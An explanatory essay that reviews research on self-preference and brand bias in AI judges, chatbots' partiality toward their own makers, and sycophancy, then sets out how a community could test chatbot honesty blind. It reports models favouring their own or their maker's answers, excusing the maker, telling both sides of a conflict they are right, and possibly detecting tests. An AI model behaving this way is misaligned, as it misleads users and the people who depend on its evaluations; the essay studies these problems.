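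In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations*, Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues (2025) had ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 judge one another's writing. Each model wrote a blog post of about 200 words for each of ten titles, 30 in all. All three models then judged the posts with no names, with the true names and with two sets of false names. They chose the best post for each title and rated every post for coherence, informativeness and conciseness.

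The table shows how often each judge chose the post it had written. A judge with no preference would choose its own post about a third of the time.

| Judge | No names | True names | False names |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 50% | 45% | 26% when labelled Gemini |
| Gemini | 45% | 11% | 51% when labelled Claude |
| Claude | 47% | 60% | 18% when labelled Gemini; 54% when labelled ChatGPT |

The posts in each row are the same, so their quality cannot explain the changes. In general, Claude's name raised a post's chances and Gemini's name lowered them, even when Gemini was the judge. The largest change in vote share was 50 percentage points.

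The ratings changed by at most 12 points on a 100-point scale. Votes can change much more than ratings because a small drop in rating can turn a narrow winner into a loser. Labels affected ratings for informativeness most and ratings for conciseness hardly at all, perhaps because a judge can see directly whether a post is concise.

Saraf and colleagues also conclude that the judges favoured posts they believed to be their own, but their figures don't support this well. Gemini usually rejected its own posts when they were labelled as Gemini's, and Claude still chose its own posts 54% of the time when they were labelled as ChatGPT's. Reputation explains Gemini's behaviour better than self-preference does.

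The experiment is too small to show how large these effects usually are. It used ten titles, and the paper gives no confidence intervals or significance tests. Percentages such as 11.32% cannot come from ten votes, so the judges must have voted repeatedly on the same posts, but the paper does not report how many times. Repeated votes can show whether a judge is consistent, but they don't show how it would vote on other posts. The three models are also old, and newer judges may have learned different reputations.

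### Self-preference with hidden names

Ansari and colleagues used 620 questions that practising US doctors had submitted to an online medical service. Eight models answered every question, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Alibaba's Qwen family. Each model then ranked all eight answers from best to worst. The answers appeared in shuffled order, without the names of the models that wrote them.

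The main measure, Answer Rank Bias, compares where a judge ranks its own answer with where the other judges rank it. If the other seven judges rank an answer fifth on average and the model that wrote it ranks it third, the bias is 5 − 3, or +2 places. Writing good answers does not by itself give a model a high bias, because the other judges can rank those answers highly too.

On average, judges ranked their own answers 1.22 places higher than the other judges ranked them, out of a possible seven. All eight judges showed some bias, but the amount varied widely. The table shows average ranks for five of them, calculated from the study's published results.

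| Judge | Average rank from the other judges | Average rank from itself | Answer Rank Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.7 | 1.7 | +2.94 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 4.1 | 2.8 | +1.24 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0 | 1.0 | +0.97 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 6.6 | 5.9 | +0.73 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 7.0 | 6.7 | +0.32 |

The other judges ranked GPT-5.6 Sol's answers near the middle, but Sol usually ranked them first or second. The other OpenAI model had the second-largest bias, at +2.22. This is a practical problem because OpenAI's models are the most common judges in medical AI testing, according to a review that Ansari and colleagues cite.

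A judge can also get a positive self-preference figure by judging badly, without favouring itself. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this explanation on older models. They took cases in which a judge had written the worse of two answers, then replaced its answer with one from another model that was also worse than the competing answer. If the judge had been favouring itself, it should have chosen the replacement much less often than its own answer.

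Judges usually did not favor their own inferior answers much more than other models' inferior answers. On one set of questions, a small Qwen model gave its own inferior answers a 37.6% chance of winning, on average, and gave other models' inferior answers about 33%. Across the experiments that Roytburg and colleagues repeated, judges' uncertainty about which answer was better accounted for an average of 89.6% of the self-preference that earlier methods had measured, though some bias remained.

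Poor judgment could explain the results for the Qwen judges in the medical study. A judge that can't tell good answers from bad ones will tend to rank its own near the middle, which is higher than the other judges rank them if those judges put them near the bottom. Poor judgment cannot explain the results for Claude Opus 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, because random ranking would have moved Opus's answers down and left Sol's roughly where the other judges put them.

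Alternatively, a model may recommend the treatment it has learned to consider best, then rank answers highly if they recommend the same treatment. Its rankings would be consistent with its own recommendation, and sometimes correct. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) tested judges on questions with known answers and found that strong models often preferred their own answers because those answers were better. But judges also favoured their own wrong answers, particularly on tasks they did badly. In the medical study, only doctors could determine which answers deserved their rank, and they have not yet finished their review.

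Ansari and colleagues then repeated the ranking for 200 of the questions with every author's name visible. The average bias was +1.240 places with the names hidden and about +1.15 with them visible, a change of −0.094. Hiding the names therefore did not reduce self-preference, which was about 8% lower when they were visible.

The names may still have affected the rankings. If seeing Claude's name led every judge, including Claude, to move Claude's answer up one place, the gap between Claude's ranking of that answer and the other judges' would stay the same, and so would Answer Rank Bias. The measure would therefore miss the effect of a reputation that all the judges share. Saraf and colleagues reported roughly that kind of effect, so the two studies are compatible.

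### Separating style from names

An AI judge can favour its own writing without recognising it. Language models estimate how likely each next word is, and *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) explains that AI judges tend to give higher scores to text they find likely. They often find text from their own model family likely.

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed writing style from the comparison by having ten models each choose 20 ingredients for a story from a list of 200 ready-made sentences, instead of writing anything. The models then rated one another's selections for qualities such as originality and coherence on a seven-point scale. Each model's choices were distinctive enough that a simple program could identify the model behind a selection about half the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

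Without labels, the judges showed no overall self-preference after the researchers controlled for the quality of the selections and the strictness of each judge. This result depends partly on how the researchers treated two judges that gave nearly everything the same one or two scores. A simple analysis that included those two found a small self-preference of 0.18 points, but an analysis that let the bias vary by judge found no reliable average effect.

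The researchers then labelled each selection either "your own selection" or "another language model", sometimes falsely. The same selections scored 0.43 points higher when labelled as the judge's own. It made no difference who had really chosen them. No company's name appeared, so a company's reputation could not have caused the gap.

In a further test, the judges rated research proposals that another model had rewritten to make their style more uniform. The difference was smaller, about 0.2 points on a ten-point scale. The "own" label raised novelty ratings but slightly lowered feasibility ratings, so it did not simply make the judges more generous.

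An "own" label had a clear effect here, but names barely changed self-preference in the medical study. One possible reason is that a judge may not recognize its own name. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji, 2025) used GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash through their APIs, without the usual instructions that tell a chatbot what it is. When asked which version of Claude they were, both models answered Claude 2.0. A judge that misidentifies itself in this way would have no reason to treat "ChatGPT" as a label for its own work.

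The same researchers could therefore assign each model a true or false identity. In one experiment, GPT-4o read a description of a hospital's proposed medical chatbot and rated its safety. When told it was ChatGPT, it rated a GPT-based chatbot 4.77 out of 7 on average and a Gemini-based one 4.61. When told it was Gemini, it rated the GPT-based chatbot 4.57 and the Gemini-based one 5.12.

This resembles a brand effect on an informal safety assessment, since the judge saw no answers and the descriptions differed only in which company's model the chatbot used. Gemini was less consistent, rating a Claude-based chatbot as safer than a Gemini-based one even when it could identify itself as Gemini. Both models are old, and Lehr and colleagues did not ask them to judge a chatbot's actual behaviour.

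Malacaria and Zhang (2026), in *Structured but Fragile*, found no average self-preference when AI judges saw their own names on other models' plans. Four models each chose security measures to protect a computer network on a limited budget, then judged the plans. The researchers put one model's name on another's plan, so that Claude, for example, saw ChatGPT's plan under the name "Claude". They compared the score with the one the same judge had given the plan when it had no name on it.

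Across 108 such comparisons, the average change was 0.0 on a six-point scale. ChatGPT raised the score by 0.33 when a plan carried its name and Claude by 0.11, while Gemini lowered it by 0.26 and Grok by 0.19. These changes cancel out in the average. They could still be real effects, but Malacaria and Zhang give no margins of error for them. The experiment also cannot show whether the judges liked their own style, because the plans were lists of security measures with little style to recognise, and no judge saw its own plan under its own name.

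The judges responded strongly to other labels. When Malacaria and Zhang called a deliberately poor plan "optimal defender", its average score rose from 1.76 to 3.44. A company's name seems to have had much less influence than a direct statement about quality. A test organiser who hides the names but labels one answer "improved version" could still bias the result.

Hiding names therefore works well against bias from a model's reputation, which can affect the score only if the judge knows or guesses who wrote the answer. It does little to stop a judge from favoring its own style, because the judge still has to read the text. Removing the style might help, but it can also remove part of what people want to judge, as in the blind GPT-4o vote.

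No judge in these experiments rated honesty or sycophancy, but self-preference could affect those ratings too. If a judge would itself have praised the woman's bakery plan and left the warning to the last line, it may not mark down another model's reply for doing the same.

### Asking an assistant about its own maker

Users also ask AI models for opinions about the models' makers, and nobody can hide the company's name in those questions. Finke and Casper (2026), in *Corporate Loyalty*, tested whether models treat their makers more gently than other companies. They collected 206 negative news stories about seven AI companies and used 25 prompts to have 21 models from those companies discuss the stories. Some prompts asked whether to cancel a subscription, whether the story's author was biased, or what the story meant for the company's trustworthiness.

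AI judges scored how favourable each answer was to the company, from 1 to 5. The researchers adjusted the scores for differences in how damaging the stories were and how positive each model was about companies in general. They used the adjusted scores to calculate each company's "partiality", which is how much more favourable its models were about their own maker than about other companies. A partiality of 1 would mean that the models were as favourable as possible about their maker and as unfavourable as possible about every other company.

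| Company | Partiality of its models |
|---|---|
| xAI | +0.148 |
| DeepSeek | +0.082 |
| Anthropic | +0.047 |
| OpenAI | +0.036 |
| Alibaba, Meta and Google | No clear effect |

On the five-point scale, these figures equal about 0.6 points for xAI and 0.14 for OpenAI. They are relative, so a model could get a positive figure by excusing its maker or by being harsher on rivals. In one of the most extreme examples, the researchers gave Grok 4.3 a report that Grok had consulted Elon Musk's posts before answering a political question. The model replied "No changes needed" when asked how a user should change her dealings with xAI.

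Two Claude models occasionally mentioned that Anthropic had made them and advised the user to be sceptical of their analysis, which no other model did. In one case, Claude Opus 4.7 declined to say whether to boycott Anthropic because of the conflict of interest. However, a keyword search suggested that Anthropic's models questioned whether a story was genuine in 22% of answers about Anthropic, compared with 9% about other companies.

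Finke and Casper note that the newest model was the least partial at each of the four companies with a clear effect. The evidence for a trend is weak, though, because at OpenAI GPT-5.5 scored +0.031 and the much older GPT-4o scored +0.032. The researchers also point out that newer models may behave better because they can detect when they are being tested.

The study cannot show why the partiality exists. A company might have trained its models to protect its reputation, deliberately or by accident, for example by training them on its employees' writing. The models might also have developed the tendency without any such influence. But when models from the same seven companies acted as judges, they scored answers about their own makers much as they scored answers about other companies. The judges followed a detailed scoring guide and did not know which model had written each answer.

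A chatbot's partiality toward its maker matters most when the user already trusts the chatbot. Suppose a user reads that the maker misled customers, and asks the chatbot whether she should still trust the company. Committed customers tend to argue against bad news about a brand, and the chatbot may supply some of the arguments. She might reasonably treat its reply as a second opinion, even though the company she is asking about made the chatbot.

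A user would have little chance of noticing the bias, because each reply may be sensible on its own and the difference shows up only when someone compares many answers about many companies. Finke and Casper did not test whether the replies change users' opinions or report a separate result for the question about trustworthiness. Still, a user can take the simple precaution of putting the same story to a model from a company that the story does not concern.

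## How to test honesty and sycophancy without loyalty deciding the result

An online community could compare two chatbots using about 40 volunteers who each give an hour. One organiser collects the chatbots' answers and records which chatbot wrote each one. A second organiser, who never sees that record, sends the answers to the volunteers and collects their scores.

| Step | Bias it removes |
|---|---|
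| Publish the prompts, scoring rules and number of answers before collecting any | Choosing prompts that suit a favourite, or stopping the test while it is ahead |
| Send every prompt to both chatbots in a new conversation with memory off | Comparing a chatbot that knows its user with one that does not |
| Remove the names and shuffle the answers | Reading an answer more kindly because of its name, or because of its place in the order |
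| Score honesty, sycophancy and liking separately | The halo effect |
| Ask raters to guess the chatbot after scoring | None, but the guesses show whether hiding the names worked |
| Publish every answer and score, including failed runs | Posting only the results that suit a favourite |

Clinical researchers already do something similar. The *CONSORT 2025 statement*, a checklist for reports of clinical trials, includes items on where readers can find the trial's registration, protocol and data. For a forum, a dated post with the prompts and rules would be enough. Members could submit prompts from their own recent use, and a random-number generator could choose among them so that neither fans nor critics control the selection.

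The organisers should collect answers from the apps that members use. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, sent the same prompts to four companies' models through their consumer apps and their APIs. Across four measures of sycophancy, ChatGPT's rate was 82% in the app and 64% through the API. DeepSeek, by contrast, took both sides of the same conflict in 43% of cases in the app and 82% through the API. A tester who compared one company's app with another's API could easily mistake such a gap for a difference between the models.

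### Questions with known answers

The test could include 20 questions about invented painters, and the organisers would count the birth dates that each chatbot makes up.

Another 20 questions could have real answers. The organisers would ask each one twice, once neutrally and once with an answer suggested by the user. *PARROT* (Çelebi, El Hussieni and Ezerceli, 2025) similarly pairs a neutral question with a version in which an authority endorses a false answer. Without the neutral version, a tester could not tell whether a chatbot gave a wrong answer because the user suggested it or would have got the question wrong anyway.

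Half of the suggestions should be correct. If they were all wrong, a chatbot that rejected everything would get a perfect score. Sinha's *SycoBench-600* therefore measures both whether a model accepts correct suggestions and whether it resists wrong ones.

*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) used 11 challenges, from "Are you sure?" to a demand that the model correct itself immediately, and found that more aggressive wording produced more sycophantic agreement. The organisers should therefore use several wordings and give both chatbots the same ones.

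### Paired prompts from opposite sides

Most personal questions have no agreed correct answer, but a tester can still check for sycophancy by asking about the same conflict from both sides. In one prompt, the woman with the bakery plan says that her husband wants her to wait, and asks whether he is being unfair. In the other, her husband describes the same plan and the same four months of savings, and asks whether he is wrong to object. A chatbot that tells both of them they are right is agreeing with whoever asks.

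A chatbot that supports the woman's plan in both versions may simply favour taking risks. Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ELEPHANT*, the final version of their work on social sycophancy, used paired prompts to separate sycophancy from a consistent view of this kind. They took 1,591 conflicts in which a Reddit forum had cleared the writer of blame, and had GPT-4o retell each one from the other person's side. The score is simple:

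moral sycophancy = pairs in which the model clears both people / all pairs

The 11 models tested cleared both people in 48% of pairs on average, ranging from 15% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 1.5 Flash to 68% for a small Llama model. These models are old, so the figures are more useful for planning a test than for choosing a chatbot.

The score has two weaknesses that a community could partly correct. A chatbot that answered by tossing a coin would clear both people in 25% of pairs and blame both in another 25%. A sycophantic chatbot clears both much more often than it blames both, so the organisers should report both counts. A fair reader would also clear both people if the retold story left out whatever put the second person in the wrong, so both versions need to contain the same facts.

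Cheng and colleagues asked for a one-word verdict. This format is useful for testing loyal users because a single word has almost no recognisable style and needs no interpretation. However, it misses much of what people mean by sycophancy. When limited to one word, GPT-5 cleared both people in only 22% of pairs, but when it could answer at length, it accepted both people's framing of the conflict in 81%. The organisers could collect one-word verdicts as a quick check, but volunteers should also read ordinary answers.

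With 100 pairs, each chatbot would write 200 ordinary answers to personal prompts. If two volunteers read each of the 400 answers and spend three minutes on each, the reading would take 40 hours in total, or one hour for each of 40 people. No volunteer should read both halves of a pair. Volunteers would record which person each answer supports, and the organisers would match the halves afterwards.

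### Scoring honesty apart from liking

People can find a flattering answer as objective as a critical one, so asking volunteers whether an answer seems honest is not enough. Their general impression of the answer has less effect when the questions are specific. Before saying how much they liked the bakery answer, volunteers could record whether it says that four months of savings may be too little, whether it praises the plan before mentioning any risk, and whether it makes a claim that the facts in the prompt do not support.

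Volunteers should score warmth separately from sycophancy, so that someone who dislikes a chummy tone can say so without calling the answer sycophantic. One experiment in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* varied the friendliness of a reply separately from its verdict, and friendliness did not affect how far participants thought they were in the right.

Volunteers also need practice. The three people who checked the scoring in *ELEPHANT* first labelled a trial batch and discussed their disagreements, and afterwards agreed well. Volunteers could practise on answers from a third chatbot, so that the discussion reveals nothing about A or B. An AI judge would save time but might favour its own company's answers.

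### Measuring the effect of loyalty

The blind test compares the chatbots, but it does not show how much loyalty would have changed the result. To measure that, the organisers need to have people who use A and people who don't rate the same answers, and show A's name on its answers to a random half of each group.

In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) gave people false descriptions of a model's capability. They recommend either hiding names or measuring expectations whenever an evaluation depends on users' judgments. A short question about how honest people expect A to be would therefore be a useful addition.

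Suppose the average honesty ratings, out of 10, are as follows:

| Who rated A's answers | Name shown | Name hidden | Effect of the name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users of A | 6.4 | 5.6 | +0.8 |
| Non-users | 5.4 | 5.5 | −0.1 |

The estimated loyalty effect is the difference between the two effects of the name:

(6.4 − 5.6) − (5.4 − 5.5) = 0.8 − (−0.1) = 0.9 points

Subtracting the non-users' figure removes the effect of A's general reputation on everyone. With the name hidden, users rated A's answers only 0.1 points higher than non-users did, so they had little special liking for A's style. A tester who compared only the ratings with the name showing would have found a gap of 1.0 and could not have told how much of it came from loyalty and how much from a liking for A's style.

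The 0.9 points could still include something other than loyalty. Nobody assigned people at random to use A, and its users may know from experience that it rarely invents facts. The organisers can partly address this by asking users how much they would miss A. If the name has a larger effect on those who would miss it most, attachment is a more likely explanation. The organisers can also use answers whose honesty they have already checked. If A invented a birth date and its users still rated the answer higher with the name showing, their experience of A made their ratings less accurate.

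The estimate could also be too low. If some users recognise A's style when its name is hidden, loyalty affects their blind ratings too. Loyal users may also show their bias mainly by marking down B, so the organisers should repeat the comparison with B's answers.

This experiment needs many more people than the blind test. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 2 points, a study with 50 people in each of the four groups would estimate the loyalty effect to within about 1.1 points, so it could not distinguish an effect of 0.9 points from zero. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect that size, the study would need about 155 people per group, or 620 in total. Having each person rate several answers would reduce that number somewhat.

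### What false labels add, and what they cost

The organisers could also swap the names on some of A's and B's answers. With true names, a user of A who rates its answers higher can say she has good reason to trust A. That defence fails if she also rates B's answers higher when they carry A's name. False names also help when raters might recognise a chatbot's style, because the label gives them a reason to doubt their guess.

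The drawback of using false labels is that the organisers have to deceive people. Morabito and colleagues had their plan approved by an ethics board, paid their participants, and explained the false descriptions at the end of the session. An online community usually has no ethics board, and its members may trust its next test less after they learn that it misled them. A screenshot of a dishonest answer under the wrong company's name could also keep spreading long after the organisers had corrected it.

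Warning volunteers that some labels may be false would make the test more honest, but it would probably weaken the labels' effect because people would pay less attention to them. Most communities should leave false labels to researchers and compare judgments made with the true names shown to judgments made with the names hidden.

### Checking whether the blinding worked

Medical researchers check for identity leaks by asking patients which treatment they think they received. They often summarise the guesses with Bang's blinding index:

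Bang's index = (correct guesses − incorrect guesses) / all raters

Suppose 100 volunteers each read an answer by A and guess whether A or B wrote it. If 60 are right, 20 are wrong and 20 are unsure, the index is (60 − 20) / 100 = 0.40. It would be 1 if everyone guessed right, 0 if right and wrong guesses balanced, and −1 if everyone guessed wrong. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.24 to 0.56, so some volunteers probably did better than chance.

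Muñoz Laguna, Kolahi and Bang (2025), in *Unmasking three blinding indices for randomized controlled trials*, list 0.2 as a strict limit for successful blinding and 0.3 as a looser one, but they warn against relying too heavily on either. They also calculate the index for a test in which well-known soloists compared violins blind, and get −0.09 for new violins and 0.14 for old ones, which is consistent with guessing.

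Bang's index can mislead when one product is much more famous than the other. *A simple blinding index for randomized controlled trials* describes an acupuncture trial in which 33 of 44 patients who had real acupuncture guessed that it was real. The index for them is 0.50, which suggests that the blinding failed. But 36 of 45 patients who had sham acupuncture also guessed that theirs was real, so the guesses revealed almost nothing about which treatment patients had received. Volunteers might similarly answer "ChatGPT" whatever they have read. The organisers should check whether people name A more often after reading A's answers than after reading B's.

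An "unsure" answer can also hide a real suspicion. *A mixed methods approach to assess the reliability of a test* reports a surgical trial in which 26 patients took part in such a check. When unsure patients had to choose, the index rose from 0.15 to 0.38 in one group and fell from 0.31 to 0.08 in the other. With so few patients, a handful of answers could cause changes of this size, but the organisers could ask unsure volunteers for their best guess and report both results with little extra effort.

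The index works best with two chatbots. If volunteers guessed at random among four, they would be right 25% of the time and wrong 75%, giving an index of −0.50 even though the blinding was perfect.

### When to ask for guesses, and what they mean

Volunteers should guess which chatbot wrote the answer after submitting their scores but before learning any names. If they had to guess before scoring, they might look for clues instead of judging the answer. If they guessed after learning the names, they may sincerely believe they had recognised the chatbot all along.

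They should also guess before they hear which chatbot did better. Lensen, Afroz and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating blinding in trials of endometrial scratching*, surveyed 278 women in two trials of a fertility procedure that turned out not to affect the chance of pregnancy. Some of the women already knew whether they had conceived when they guessed whether they had received the real procedure or a sham. Among them, all nine who conceived after the real procedure guessed that it was real, but five of the eight who conceived after the sham also guessed that theirs was real. They seem to have inferred the treatment from the good result.

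A loyal user could make the same inference from an answer she likes. If she assumes that every good answer comes from A, she will be right whenever A wrote a good one, even if she didn't recognise its style.

A correct guess can also reflect a real difference in quality. In *Efficacy and target engagement of dopamine agonist pramipexole for anhedonic depression*, 18 patients correctly guessed they had received the drug, and 11 of them mentioned that they had improved. If A admits ignorance more often than B, well-informed volunteers will use that to identify A. Making the two chatbots equally honest would improve the blinding index but remove the difference the test is meant to find.

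The organisers should therefore ask for the reason behind each guess. "It used its usual emojis" means the user recognised the product by something unrelated to honesty, much as most of the women who correctly identified the real fertility procedure cited pain, whereas "It admitted that it didn't know" describes the behaviour under test. People cannot always explain their guesses accurately, so the reasons are only a guide. *Dual‐Wavelength Laser Therapy for Painful Diabetic Peripheral Neuropathy* had a similar limitation. Its patients mostly based their guesses on whether they felt better, but the researchers asked only after treatment ended and could not rule out other clues.

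### Why a few screenshots cannot rank two models

Surge AI's raters marked 9% of GPT-4o's answers and 2% of GPT-5's as sycophantic. If those were the true rates for models A and B, and someone posted five randomly chosen answers from each, A would look more sycophantic only about 35% of the time. The two would tie about 59% of the time, usually because neither had given a sycophantic answer, and B would look worse about 6% of the time. Real screenshots are even less informative because people choose which ones to post.

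A standard formula gives the number of answers needed from each model:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5% when the models are the same, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance (80% power) of detecting the difference if it is real. For rates of 9% and 2%, the result is 7.84 × 0.1015 / 0.0049, or roughly 160 answers per model.

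The *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* warns that smaller differences need far more answers. Telling a 9% rate from a 6% rate would take about 1,200 answers per model, but about 46 pairs would be enough if one chatbot cleared both people in 40% of paired prompts and the other in 15%. Twenty questions about invented painters can reliably reveal only a very large gap, such as one chatbot inventing dates 70% of the time and another 30%.

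The 160 answers must also be independent, so they should come from different prompts. Klem and Peters sent each prompt to the apps three times, and on the measures scored by an AI judge, the three answers received the same score in 76% of cases. Repeating a prompt therefore adds some information, but much less than a new prompt would. If answers to the same prompt had a correlation of 0.5, ten answers to each of 16 prompts would be worth only about 29 independent answers. The two halves of a pair are not fully independent either, because they describe the same conflict, which is one reason to collect 200 answers instead of 160.

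Finally, the organisers should not check the results repeatedly and stop as soon as one chatbot is ahead. According to the CONSORT explanation, five interim checks at the usual 5% threshold raise the risk of a false positive to about 19%.

### What the controls cost

**Removing style.** The organisers could make the chatbots harder to recognise by rewriting all the answers in one plain style, but this could also remove the flattery. An earlier version of *ELEPHANT* by Cheng and colleagues distinguishes behaviours in the wording, such as emotional validation and hedging, from those in the substance, such as accepting a doubtful assumption. Cutting "brave" and "well thought through" from the bakery answer would remove the words that made it sycophantic. It is safer to remove only names and other direct identifiers from the main set, then rewrite a small sample and see whether the result changes.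 If A's advantage disappears in the rewritten sample, it depended on style, but the organisers still won't know whether raters recognised the style or simply liked it.

A fixed list of prompts prevents people from choosing ones that suit their favourite chatbot, but it leaves out what a real user might say next. The woman with the bakery plan might argue with the first answer, mention a loan, or ask again the next day. Klem and Peters studied only interpersonal conflicts and caution that their results may not apply to other kinds of sycophancy or to long conversations. Using members' own prompts makes the test more realistic for their community, but a forum of programmers would still learn little about how a chatbot treats someone who is lonely. The organisers will also need new prompts for each test, because companies could train later models on the published ones.

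**Turning memory off.** Starting a new conversation with each chatbot gives both the same starting point, but many people use a chatbot that remembers them. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025), participants compared answers that a model wrote with and without the context of their past conversations, and rated how closely each reflected their perspective. A community could add a similar comparison, in which volunteers send a few prompts from their own accounts with memory on and off, and an organiser shuffles the answers before returning them. The volunteers would have to share some private information with the organiser, and they could tell that memory was on if an answer mentioned their pet or employer.

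Even that comparison would not show how trust develops over months of use. A longer trial could randomly assign people to A or B behind the same plain interface and test their judgment at intervals. It would take far more than an hour of each volunteer's time, and the longer people used a chatbot, the more likely they would be to recognise it.
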